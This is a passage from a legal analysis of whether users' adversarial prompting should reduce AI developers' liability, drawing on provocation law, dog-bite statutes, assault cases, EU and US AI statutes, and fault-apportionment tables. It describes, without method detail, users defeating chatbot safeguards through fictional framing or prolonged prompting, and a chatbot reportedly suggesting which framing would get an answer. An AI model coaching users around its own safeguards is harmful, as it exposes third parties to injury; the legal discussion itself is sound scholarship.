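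Reducing the damages a company owes victims would leave them undercompensated whenever the user could not pay the rest, which joint and several liability is meant to prevent. Reducing a fine is less objectionable because fines normally go to the state, but it could still weaken the company's incentive to take precautions. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible for fines than for damages, though it is open to doubt in both cases.

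### Testing the safeguards instead of self-control

One way to save the analogy is to replace the ordinary person with a reasonably protected system. A court would ask whether such a system would also have produced the output in response to the same prompts. It could borrow the distinction from *Camplin* and *Holley*. The court would consider everything the user did when deciding how severe the pressure was, but it would not lower the standard for a developer whose safeguards were unusually weak.

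Asking whether reasonable safeguards would also have failed is a sensible test, but it leads to a different kind of result from the provocation defence. Even if an ordinary person might have reacted as the killer did, the killer still committed a serious wrong, which is why the law convicts him of manslaughter. If reasonable safeguards would also have failed, the developer may have done nothing wrong at all. If they would have prevented the harm, the developer's carelessness caused it and the developer should pay damages. Partial reduction has no natural place in this test, and a court applying it would be deciding an ordinary negligence claim.

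Criminal law already has similar rules. In Britain, a large company can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by people who perform services for it, even if its managers knew nothing. It has a complete defence if its prevention procedures were reasonable. Chatbot users do not normally perform services for the company, so the offence would not cover them, but a legislature could write a comparable one. In its discussion of Florida, Mondaq says that a developer may lack the necessary state of mind if the misuse was unforeseeable and contrary to reasonable design precautions.

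The test is hard to apply because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. Suppose an evening of prompting like the one in case B succeeds against the developer's model 20% of the time and would succeed against a reasonably protected model 2% of the time. Nine out of ten successful attempts would have failed against that model, so the stranger would have a strong case. If the reasonably protected model's rate were 15% instead, three quarters of the successful attempts would have succeeded anyway, and the stranger would probably lose.

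Some courts award damages in proportion to the chance that carelessness caused the harm, mainly in cases about medical treatment or industrial disease. Under that approach, the stranger might recover a quarter of his loss on the second set of figures. This is a partial reduction, but it reflects uncertainty about causation.

The test would matter more under strict liability, where a developer with reasonable safeguards can still be liable. A legislature might decide that such a developer should pay less when an exceptionally determined user defeated those safeguards. It could call this provocation but would not need to, because it would be giving the developer credit for taking care. It would also have to explain why the injured stranger should receive less compensation as a result.

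### Developers that invite the provocation

The second refinement adapts the rule on self-induced provocation. In *Edwards*, a blackmailer could not ordinarily rely on his victim's predictable anger. A developer that advertises a chatbot with few limits should likewise have trouble complaining when users test those limits. The same applies to a developer if its chatbot tells a user which fictional framing will get an answer, as the Raines say ChatGPT did.

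This is fair, but it is hard to decide which developers it covers. Every developer of a chatbot trains it to comply with requests, since a chatbot that did not would be useless. If that training were enough to rule out the defence, no chatbot developer could plead provocation. The Law Commission could not draw this line for human defendants either.

A workable rule would distinguish ordinary helpfulness from a decision to weaken refusals. A developer whose model refuses too many questions about medicines does not invite adversarial prompting by training it to answer them, if it checks that the model still refuses requests for help with poisoning. A developer does invite such prompting if it removes refusals on all topics because they annoy customers and then promotes the model as uncensored. The deployers in the two Chinese prosecutions went further by rewriting their system prompts.

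Negligence law can already take all of this into account. Advertising a model as having few limits makes attempts to obtain harmful outputs more foreseeable, and training it to stop refusing may itself be the careless act. In *Weirum*, the radio station was liable because its contest encouraged the driving that killed someone. If a company deliberately helps users commit crimes, as Backpage's managers did, the same evidence can support a criminal charge. The rule on self-induced provocation is useful only as an exception to a provocation defence, so a legal system that never adopts the defence does not need the rule.

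### The three cases

In case A, the user gets past the safeguards by saying that she is writing a short story. The company's liability should depend on what a reasonable system would have done with that request. It might have discussed the character's feelings, left out dangerous details, and still been useful to a real novelist. If so, the company is at fault. A court could consider reducing her damages for her own share of the fault, taking into account her age and mental state, but she did the company no wrong that would justify a further reduction. She survived, so no homicide charge arises.

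Case B is the clearest example of a provoked output. If reasonable safeguards and monitoring would not have worked either, a negligence claim against the company should fail, and the stranger must seek compensation from the user. If those measures would have worked, the company should compensate the stranger in full and try to recover the user's share from him. The model's repeated refusals help the company show that it had safeguards against such requests, but they also suggest that the deployer had time to intervene. A prosecutor would need much more, such as proof that managers had ignored specific warnings about this kind of attack.

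In case C, the user asks a plain question about cleaning products and gets a dangerous answer. The developer cannot blame adversarial prompting, but the error may have been just as hard to prevent, perhaps because the products were new or their labels were misleading. A court would allow for that difficulty in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, and it can do the same in cases A and B when the difficulty comes from the user.

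## Rules that weigh the conduct of the person who provoked

Dog-bite law fits an AI company's position better than homicide law does in one respect. The dog reacts to the provocation, but the injured person sues its owner, who may have been calm or absent. Similarly, a chatbot reacts to the user's prompts, but the company is the defendant.

### The normal dog in Illinois

*Animal attacks or injuries*, a section of Illinois's Animal Control Act, makes an owner liable for the full amount of the injury if a dog or other animal attacks or injures someone "without provocation". The injured person must have been behaving peaceably in a place where he or she had a right to be, but does not have to prove that the owner was careless or knew the animal was dangerous. If there was provocation, the owner owes nothing unless the injured person can bring a common-law claim by proving that the owner knew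 of the animal's dangerous disposition.

The Illinois legislature did not define provocation, so judges had to. In *Nelson v. Lewis* (1976), a girl of two and a half was playing crack-the-whip with other children when she came off the end of the line and stepped or fell on the tail of a Dalmatian that was chewing a bone. The dog scratched her eye and permanently damaged a tear duct. The Illinois Appellate Court held that she had provoked the dog, and that her age and lack of intent did not matter because the legislature had not wanted courts to inquire into people's states of mind in these cases. But it added that the dog had not reacted viciously or out of all proportion to what she did.

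In *Robinson v. Meadows* (1990), a girl not quite four years old was visiting the defendants with her mother when someone knocked at the door. The defendants' two dogs ran to the door barking, the girl screamed, and one dog tore her lip and wounded her face and neck. The jury found for the owners, but the appeal court held them liable because so savage an attack was out of proportion to a child's scream. The court also pointed out that a literal definition of provocation would excuse too much. If any outside stimulus were enough, an owner would not be liable when a dog excited by a passing bicycle bit the child riding it.

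The test took its present form in the Illinois Appellate Court's *Kirkham v. Will* (2000). Mary Kirkham broke her ankle while walking up a driveway when, by her account, a dog bit her and made her fall. The trial judge refused to use the standard jury instruction of the time, which asked whether the injured person had done something that a reasonable person should have known was likely to provoke an animal. When the jurors asked for a legal definition of provocation, he told them it meant any act, intentional or not, that one would reasonably expect to make "a normal dog in similar circumstances" react similarly, and they found for the dog's owners.

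The appeal court approved the definition and described the normal dog as average, neither unusually aggressive nor unusually docile. An owner therefore cannot excuse a bad-tempered dog by showing that something minor provoked it.

The current standard instruction, the Illinois Courts' *Liability Of Owner Or Keeper Of A Dog Or Other Animal*, adopts this definition. According to its comments, the injured person must prove that there was no provocation, and provocation by someone else counts. In *Forsyth v. Dugger* (1988), a man jumped onto the back of a pony that a 15-year-old boy was already riding. The pony walked under a tree, and the boy fell off and cut his arm badly. He lost his claim under the Act against the pony's owners, although he had not provoked the pony himself.

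Under a rule like this, the stranger in case B would recover nothing from the company if a normal chatbot would have given the same instructions after the same evening of prompting. A partial defence would only reduce the damages.

### Florida's percentages and the English Animals Act

Florida also makes owners liable for dog bites without proof of carelessness, but it has no separate rule on provocation. The Florida Statutes' *Dog owner's liability for damages to persons bitten* (2024) reduces the owner's liability by the percentage that the bitten person's negligence contributed to the bite. Someone who carelessly teases a dog therefore loses part of the damages in Florida and may lose all of them in Illinois.

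The Florida District Court of Appeal's *Arellano v. Broward K-9/Miami K-9 Services, Inc* (2016) shows how the reduction works when a claimant's conduct was unwise but well meant. Two guard dogs escaped from a Miami business after burglars apparently cut the fence. Lisa Arellano thought the dogs belonged to a neighbour and fed and sheltered them for about five days while she looked for the owner. One of them then attacked her own dog and bit her when she intervened. The trial judge held that her actions were a superseding cause and dismissed her claim. The appeal court sent the case back for a jury to decide what share of the fault, if any, was hers. The statute has no equivalent reduction for what the burglars did.

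UK Parliament's *Animals Act 1971* (1971), which applies in England and Wales, does not mention provocation either. The keeper of a tiger or another animal of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. The keeper of a dog or a horse is liable if three conditions are met:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
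- The danger came from a characteristic that is not normal for the species, or is normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about that characteristic.

Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for Animals*, gives the example of an Alsatian that is usually docile but becomes aggressive when guarding its territory. Its keeper can be liable for a bite even if the dog has never bitten before, since Alsatians are known to behave this way. By the same reasoning, provocation could sometimes help an injured person's claim. If a keeper knows that a gentle dog turns dangerous when people goad it, the goading is one of the "particular circumstances" in which the keeper is liable for the harm it does.

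The keeper owes nothing if the damage was wholly the injured person's own fault, or if that person voluntarily accepted the risk. If the injured person was only partly at fault, the court can reduce the damages for contributory negligence. But the Act contains no general exception for the fault of a third person. If a passer-by teases a dog and it bites somebody else, the person bitten can recover full damages from the keeper, provided the three conditions are met.

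### What carries over to chatbots

The normal-dog test avoids the biggest obstacle to the argument from provocation, which is that a company does not lose self-control. An Illinois jury compares what someone did to the dog with how the dog reacted, and does not have to decide whether the owner was angry or what the dog felt. A court could likewise consider whether a model's output was out of proportion to the user's prompts. In case A, one sentence about a short story is slight provocation. If the chatbot responded with detailed and dangerous information, its output was out of proportion to that provocation, as the dog's reaction was in *Robinson*.

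Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for negligence claims. A claimant should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model's behavior closely resembles a deliberate wrong or crime, or is clearly less safe than people are entitled to expect. This would help a user whom a chatbot harmed after an ordinary question, but it would help less where the output followed hours of adversarial prompting, because people can legitimately expect less of a system under that kind of attack.

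The word "normal" causes more trouble because the companies that might face these claims decide how an average chatbot behaves, whereas dog owners have little influence over the average dog. If the companies all skimped on safeguards, a weak chatbot would be a normal one. Negligence law has already dealt with this problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court found two tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs of the time did not carry them. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. A court should therefore ask what a reasonably protected chatbot would have done, and treat the average chatbot only as evidence of that.

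*Nelson* also applies poorly to chatbots because a chatbot company invites the public to type whatever they like, while the Dalmatian's owner had not invited anyone to step on its tail. If a user accidentally elicits a dangerous answer, that looks like a fault in the product. Even in Illinois, courts have held that greeting or petting a dog is not provocation if the dog responds with a vicious attack, and asking the plain question in case C is comparable to petting the dog.

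The Illinois Courts have separate wording for an animal with an unusual and dangerous nature, under which provocation defeats the claim only if the person who provoked the animal knew about that nature. The comments cite no Illinois decision on this point, but the rule would suit a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak. Its developer could not rely on a user's prompt as a defense if the user had no reason to think the model was dangerous.

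The English requirement of knowledge would be a bad model for AI liability. Mulheron reports Lord Scott's complaint that a keeper who knows nothing about animals is more likely to escape liability than an experienced one. The same rule would reward AI developers for not testing their models, an effect Ramakrishnan fears from tort claims in general.

English law is also hard to apply to trained animals. When an officer sued over a bite from a police dog, one appeal judge thought the Act's strict liability did not apply, because the ability to respond to training is normal in German shepherds at all times. On that view, the claim depended on whether the police had been careless. Nearly everything a chatbot does results from training, so by the same reasoning a claim over its output would also depend on negligence.

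Finally, a dog injures people directly, whereas the chatbot's output in cases A and B does no harm until a person decides to act on it. No rule about dogs covers how a court should treat that decision.

### Provocation in claims for assault

A person who hits back too hard may be sued for damages as well as prosecuted. The leading case is *Fontin v Katapodis*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1962. According to the English judgment in *Lane v Holloway*, the claimant hit the defendant on the shoulder with a wooden T-square, which broke without doing much harm. The defendant picked up a sharp piece of glass he had been working with and threw it at the claimant, injuring him severely. The trial judge reduced the damages from £2,850 to £2,000 because of the provocation.

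The High Court restored the full amount. It held that provocation cannot reduce the compensation for the injury itself, though it can remove exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, and aggravated damages, which reflect the insulting way the defendant behaved.

In 1967, the English Court of Appeal followed that decision in *Lane v Holloway*. An elderly man insulted his neighbour's wife and then hit the neighbour on the shoulder. The neighbour, who was much younger, punched him in the eye so hard that he needed 19 stitches. One judge could not see why the man's compensation should depend on his having behaved badly and being "a cantankerous old man". According to Alexi, a legal research company, the decision led courts in Manitoba and Ontario to abandon the traditional Canadian view that provocation could reduce compensation.

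Common-law courts disagree about whether a claimant's contributory negligence can reduce damages for assault where provocation cannot. In *Hoebergen v Koppens* (1974), the High Court in Wellington adopted the same rule on provocation but held that New Zealand courts could reduce damages for contributory negligence. The English Court of Appeal refused to allow this in *Co-operative Group v Pritchard* (2011).

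In these cases, much as under Queensland's proposal to move provocation to sentencing, the provoker's conduct affects how severely the law punishes the defendant, but not whether the defendant did wrong. The cases go further than the proposal because they also protect the provoker's compensation. If a man who started a fight using a T-square should keep his compensation, it is hard to see why a distressed user should lose compensation for provoking a chatbot.

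A developer could object that courts are strict with people who use violence on purpose, and that a developer is at most careless. This is a fair distinction, and the law already lets a careless defendant ask for reduced damages because the claimant failed to take reasonable care of herself. *Fontin* and *Lane* only suggest that there should be no further reduction for provocation. The developer could still use the user's efforts to elicit the output to argue against punitive damages, since those efforts may show that the developer had not ignored an obvious danger.

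### Four statutes

None of the main statutes on AI and product liability uses the idea of provocation, but all four considered here affect how far a company can rely on what a user did.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Under Article 13, a court may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. If a third party's act contributed, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the third party under national law.

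A court could therefore reduce the user's damages in case A but not the stranger's in case B. The previous directive, from 1985, made the same distinction, so the main change for AI companies is that the new one expressly covers software. The new directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the example of a third party who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. A user who gets round a chatbot's safeguards and harms someone else closely resembles that third party.

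The stranger must still prove that the chatbot was defective, and the user's efforts can affect that question. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use and other circumstances. If the model produced the harmful output only under an exceptionally skilled attack, a court might find no defect, and Article 13 would then be irrelevant. The recitals also state that information is not a product. A developer could argue that a harmful answer is only information, like a passage in an e-book, and the stranger would reply that the defect is in the software that generated it. Courts have not yet settled this under the new Directive.

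The EU's AI Act regulates providers but does not itself compensate anyone. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of such misuse and warn deployers about them. They must also make their systems resilient against people who try to change the outputs by exploiting weaknesses. General chatbots do not usually count as high-risk, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing.

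Under this Act, the possibility that users will attack a system is a reason for the provider to do more. This could also help injured people, because under the Product Liability Directive a court must presume a product defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in its defence that the AI did so autonomously. A developer therefore cannot blame the model as if it were an independent person who had lost control. But the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people, so a developer can argue that the user was partly to blame.

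The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, looks more generous to developers. Among other things, it prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation the company cannot put right. A defendant is not liable if "another person" uses its system in a way the Act prohibits.

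This is a complete defence, and the company does not have to show that it had reasonable safeguards. But it covers only uses that the Act prohibits, and most of those prohibitions concern what developers and deployers intend. The user in case B commits serious crimes when he builds and uses the incendiary device, but it is doubtful that the Act prohibits his use of the chatbot. The developer would rarely need the defence, because the state would have to prove that the developer intended to encourage such crimes. The defence applies only to the attorney general's action, so it would not defeat the stranger's claim for negligence.

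### One loss under five rules

Suppose an injury causes a loss of $1,000,000, of which $600,000 is economic, such as medical bills and lost wages, and $400,000 is non-economic, such as pain. A jury finds the user 70% at fault and the developer 30%. The user has no money.

| Who is harmed, and the rule | Developer pays | Injured person bears |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger, joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $0 |
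| Stranger, several liability | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Stranger, California's mixed rule | $720,000 | $280,000 |
| User, pure comparative fault | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| User, bar on claimants mostly at fault | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Because the user has no money, the developer's right to recover $700,000 from the user under joint and several liability is worthless. Under several liability, the developer owes only its own 30%, and the stranger bears the user's share of the loss.

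California voters approved a mixed rule for negligence cases in 1986. Liability is joint and several for economic loss but only several for non-economic loss. The developer therefore owes all $600,000 of the economic loss and 30% of the $400,000 non-economic loss, or $120,000. The stranger cannot collect the other $280,000 for pain. This rule protects people with large medical bills better than people whose injuries are mainly painful or humiliating. Someone whose photograph a user had turned into a sexual image might have very little economic loss, and would be almost as badly off as under several liability.

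If the user could pay, the developer would end up paying $300,000 under all three rules.

These figures assume that the jury can divide fault between a careless company and a deliberate criminal, as California allows. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's car park, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the customer. The appeal court let the bar use those percentages to limit what it owed for non-economic loss. Florida has generally replaced joint and several liability with several liability, but where *Merrill Crossings* still applies, the jury leaves the criminal out when it divides fault. A negligent developer would then owe the stranger the full $1,000,000.

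When the user is the injured person, California applies pure comparative fault, so even a claimant who is mostly to blame can recover damages. The user in the example would recover $300,000. Many other states bar a claimant whose share of the fault exceeds a limit. Florida adopted such a rule in March 2023, according to Recording Law's *Florida Dog Bite Laws*, and a claimant there who is more than 50% at fault now recovers nothing in most negligence cases. Under this rule, a small difference in how fault is judged can decide the whole award, since a user who is 50% at fault would recover $500,000 and one who is 51% at fault would recover nothing.

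The user's poverty does not change what the developer owes in these two cases, because nobody is trying to collect from the user. But if the user cannot pay the rest of the medical bills, part of that cost may fall on hospitals, relatives or public benefits.

A provocation discount would come on top of these reductions. Suppose a court using pure comparative fault cut the developer's $300,000 liability by another third because the user had disguised her request. The jury would already have considered the disguise when it put her share of the fault at 70%, so the same conduct would reduce her damages twice.

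People who write about AI policy disagree about how much weight to give injured strangers. In a discussion on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, one commenter argued that a careless developer should bear the loss rather than a blameless stranger, who has no contract with the developer and could not have made the product safer. A second commenter agreed, and thought developers should keep some liability for misuse, especially when the user cannot pay. Dean Ball, the newsletter's author, replied to the first commenter that AI safety advocates concentrate on third-party harm at the expense of the risks ordinary businesses face. He also pointed to research that casts doubt on whether tort liability makes companies more careful. If he is right about that research, the incentive argument for joint and several liability is weaker, but the compensation argument is unaffected because the stranger still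 has medical bills to pay.

Joint and several liability also helps an injured person only if the company can pay. Oil tanker operators, an example from the same discussion, often put each ship into a separate company so that an injured person has nobody worth suing. A business could do the same with a risky chatbot. The stranger would then need either a claim against the developer of the underlying model or some form of compulsory insurance.

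### Four stages at which the user's conduct could count

A user's conduct can affect whether the company is liable, how much it pays in damages, how large a penalty it receives, and how much it can recover from the user. Who loses when the company's burden is reduced depends on the stage at which this happens.

At the liability stage, a successful argument about the user ends the claim. The misuse defence, the Illinois rule on dogs and the Texas defence all work this way. This approach suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether reasonable safeguards would have prevented the output, but it handles questions of degree poorly. In case B, the user may have tried very hard to elicit the output, and the developer may also have been careless. A court that can only choose between full liability and none has to ignore one of those facts.

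The damages stage can take account of both, and it works well when the user is the claimant. A claimant who was partly responsible for her own injury bears part of the cost, subject to the allowances courts make for age and illness. When the claimant is a stranger, reducing the damages makes an innocent person pay for the user's fault. Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive forbids such a reduction, and joint and several liability prevents it in negligence claims.

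Lowering a regulatory penalty does not reduce what the injured person receives. Most breaches of a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. When setting a fine for an AI system, the authorities consider, among other things, how responsible the company was, given the technical and organizational measures it took, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. A company could show them that a user had defeated good safeguards by unusual means.

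Regulators can also see more than a court hearing a single claim. Suppose a thousand people tried to get instructions for an incendiary device out of a chatbot. If three succeeded after hours of work, the safeguards were probably good, but if 300 succeeded within minutes, they were not. Either group could include a user who persisted for hours, so a regulator should look at the whole record before it gives the company credit for how hard one user had to work.

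The developer's claim against the user comes after the developer has compensated the stranger. At that stage, a court can give full weight to the user's persistence, lies and criminal intent without reducing the stranger's compensation. In the example above, the developer could claim $700,000 from the user under joint and several liability, or $420,000 (70% of the economic loss) under California's mixed rule. Under several liability it could claim nothing, because it would not have paid any of the user's share.

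A developer might try to recover more through its terms of service. If the terms required users to reimburse the company for any claim resulting from their misuse, it could demand the entire $1,000,000, including the 30% for which it was to blame. Courts usually interpret such clauses narrowly when a company wants someone else to pay for its own negligence, and consumer law may prevent it from enforcing them against individuals. Such a claim also makes little sense against the user in case A, because a court would already have reduced her damages for her share of the fault, and reimbursing the company would take away some or all of what was left.
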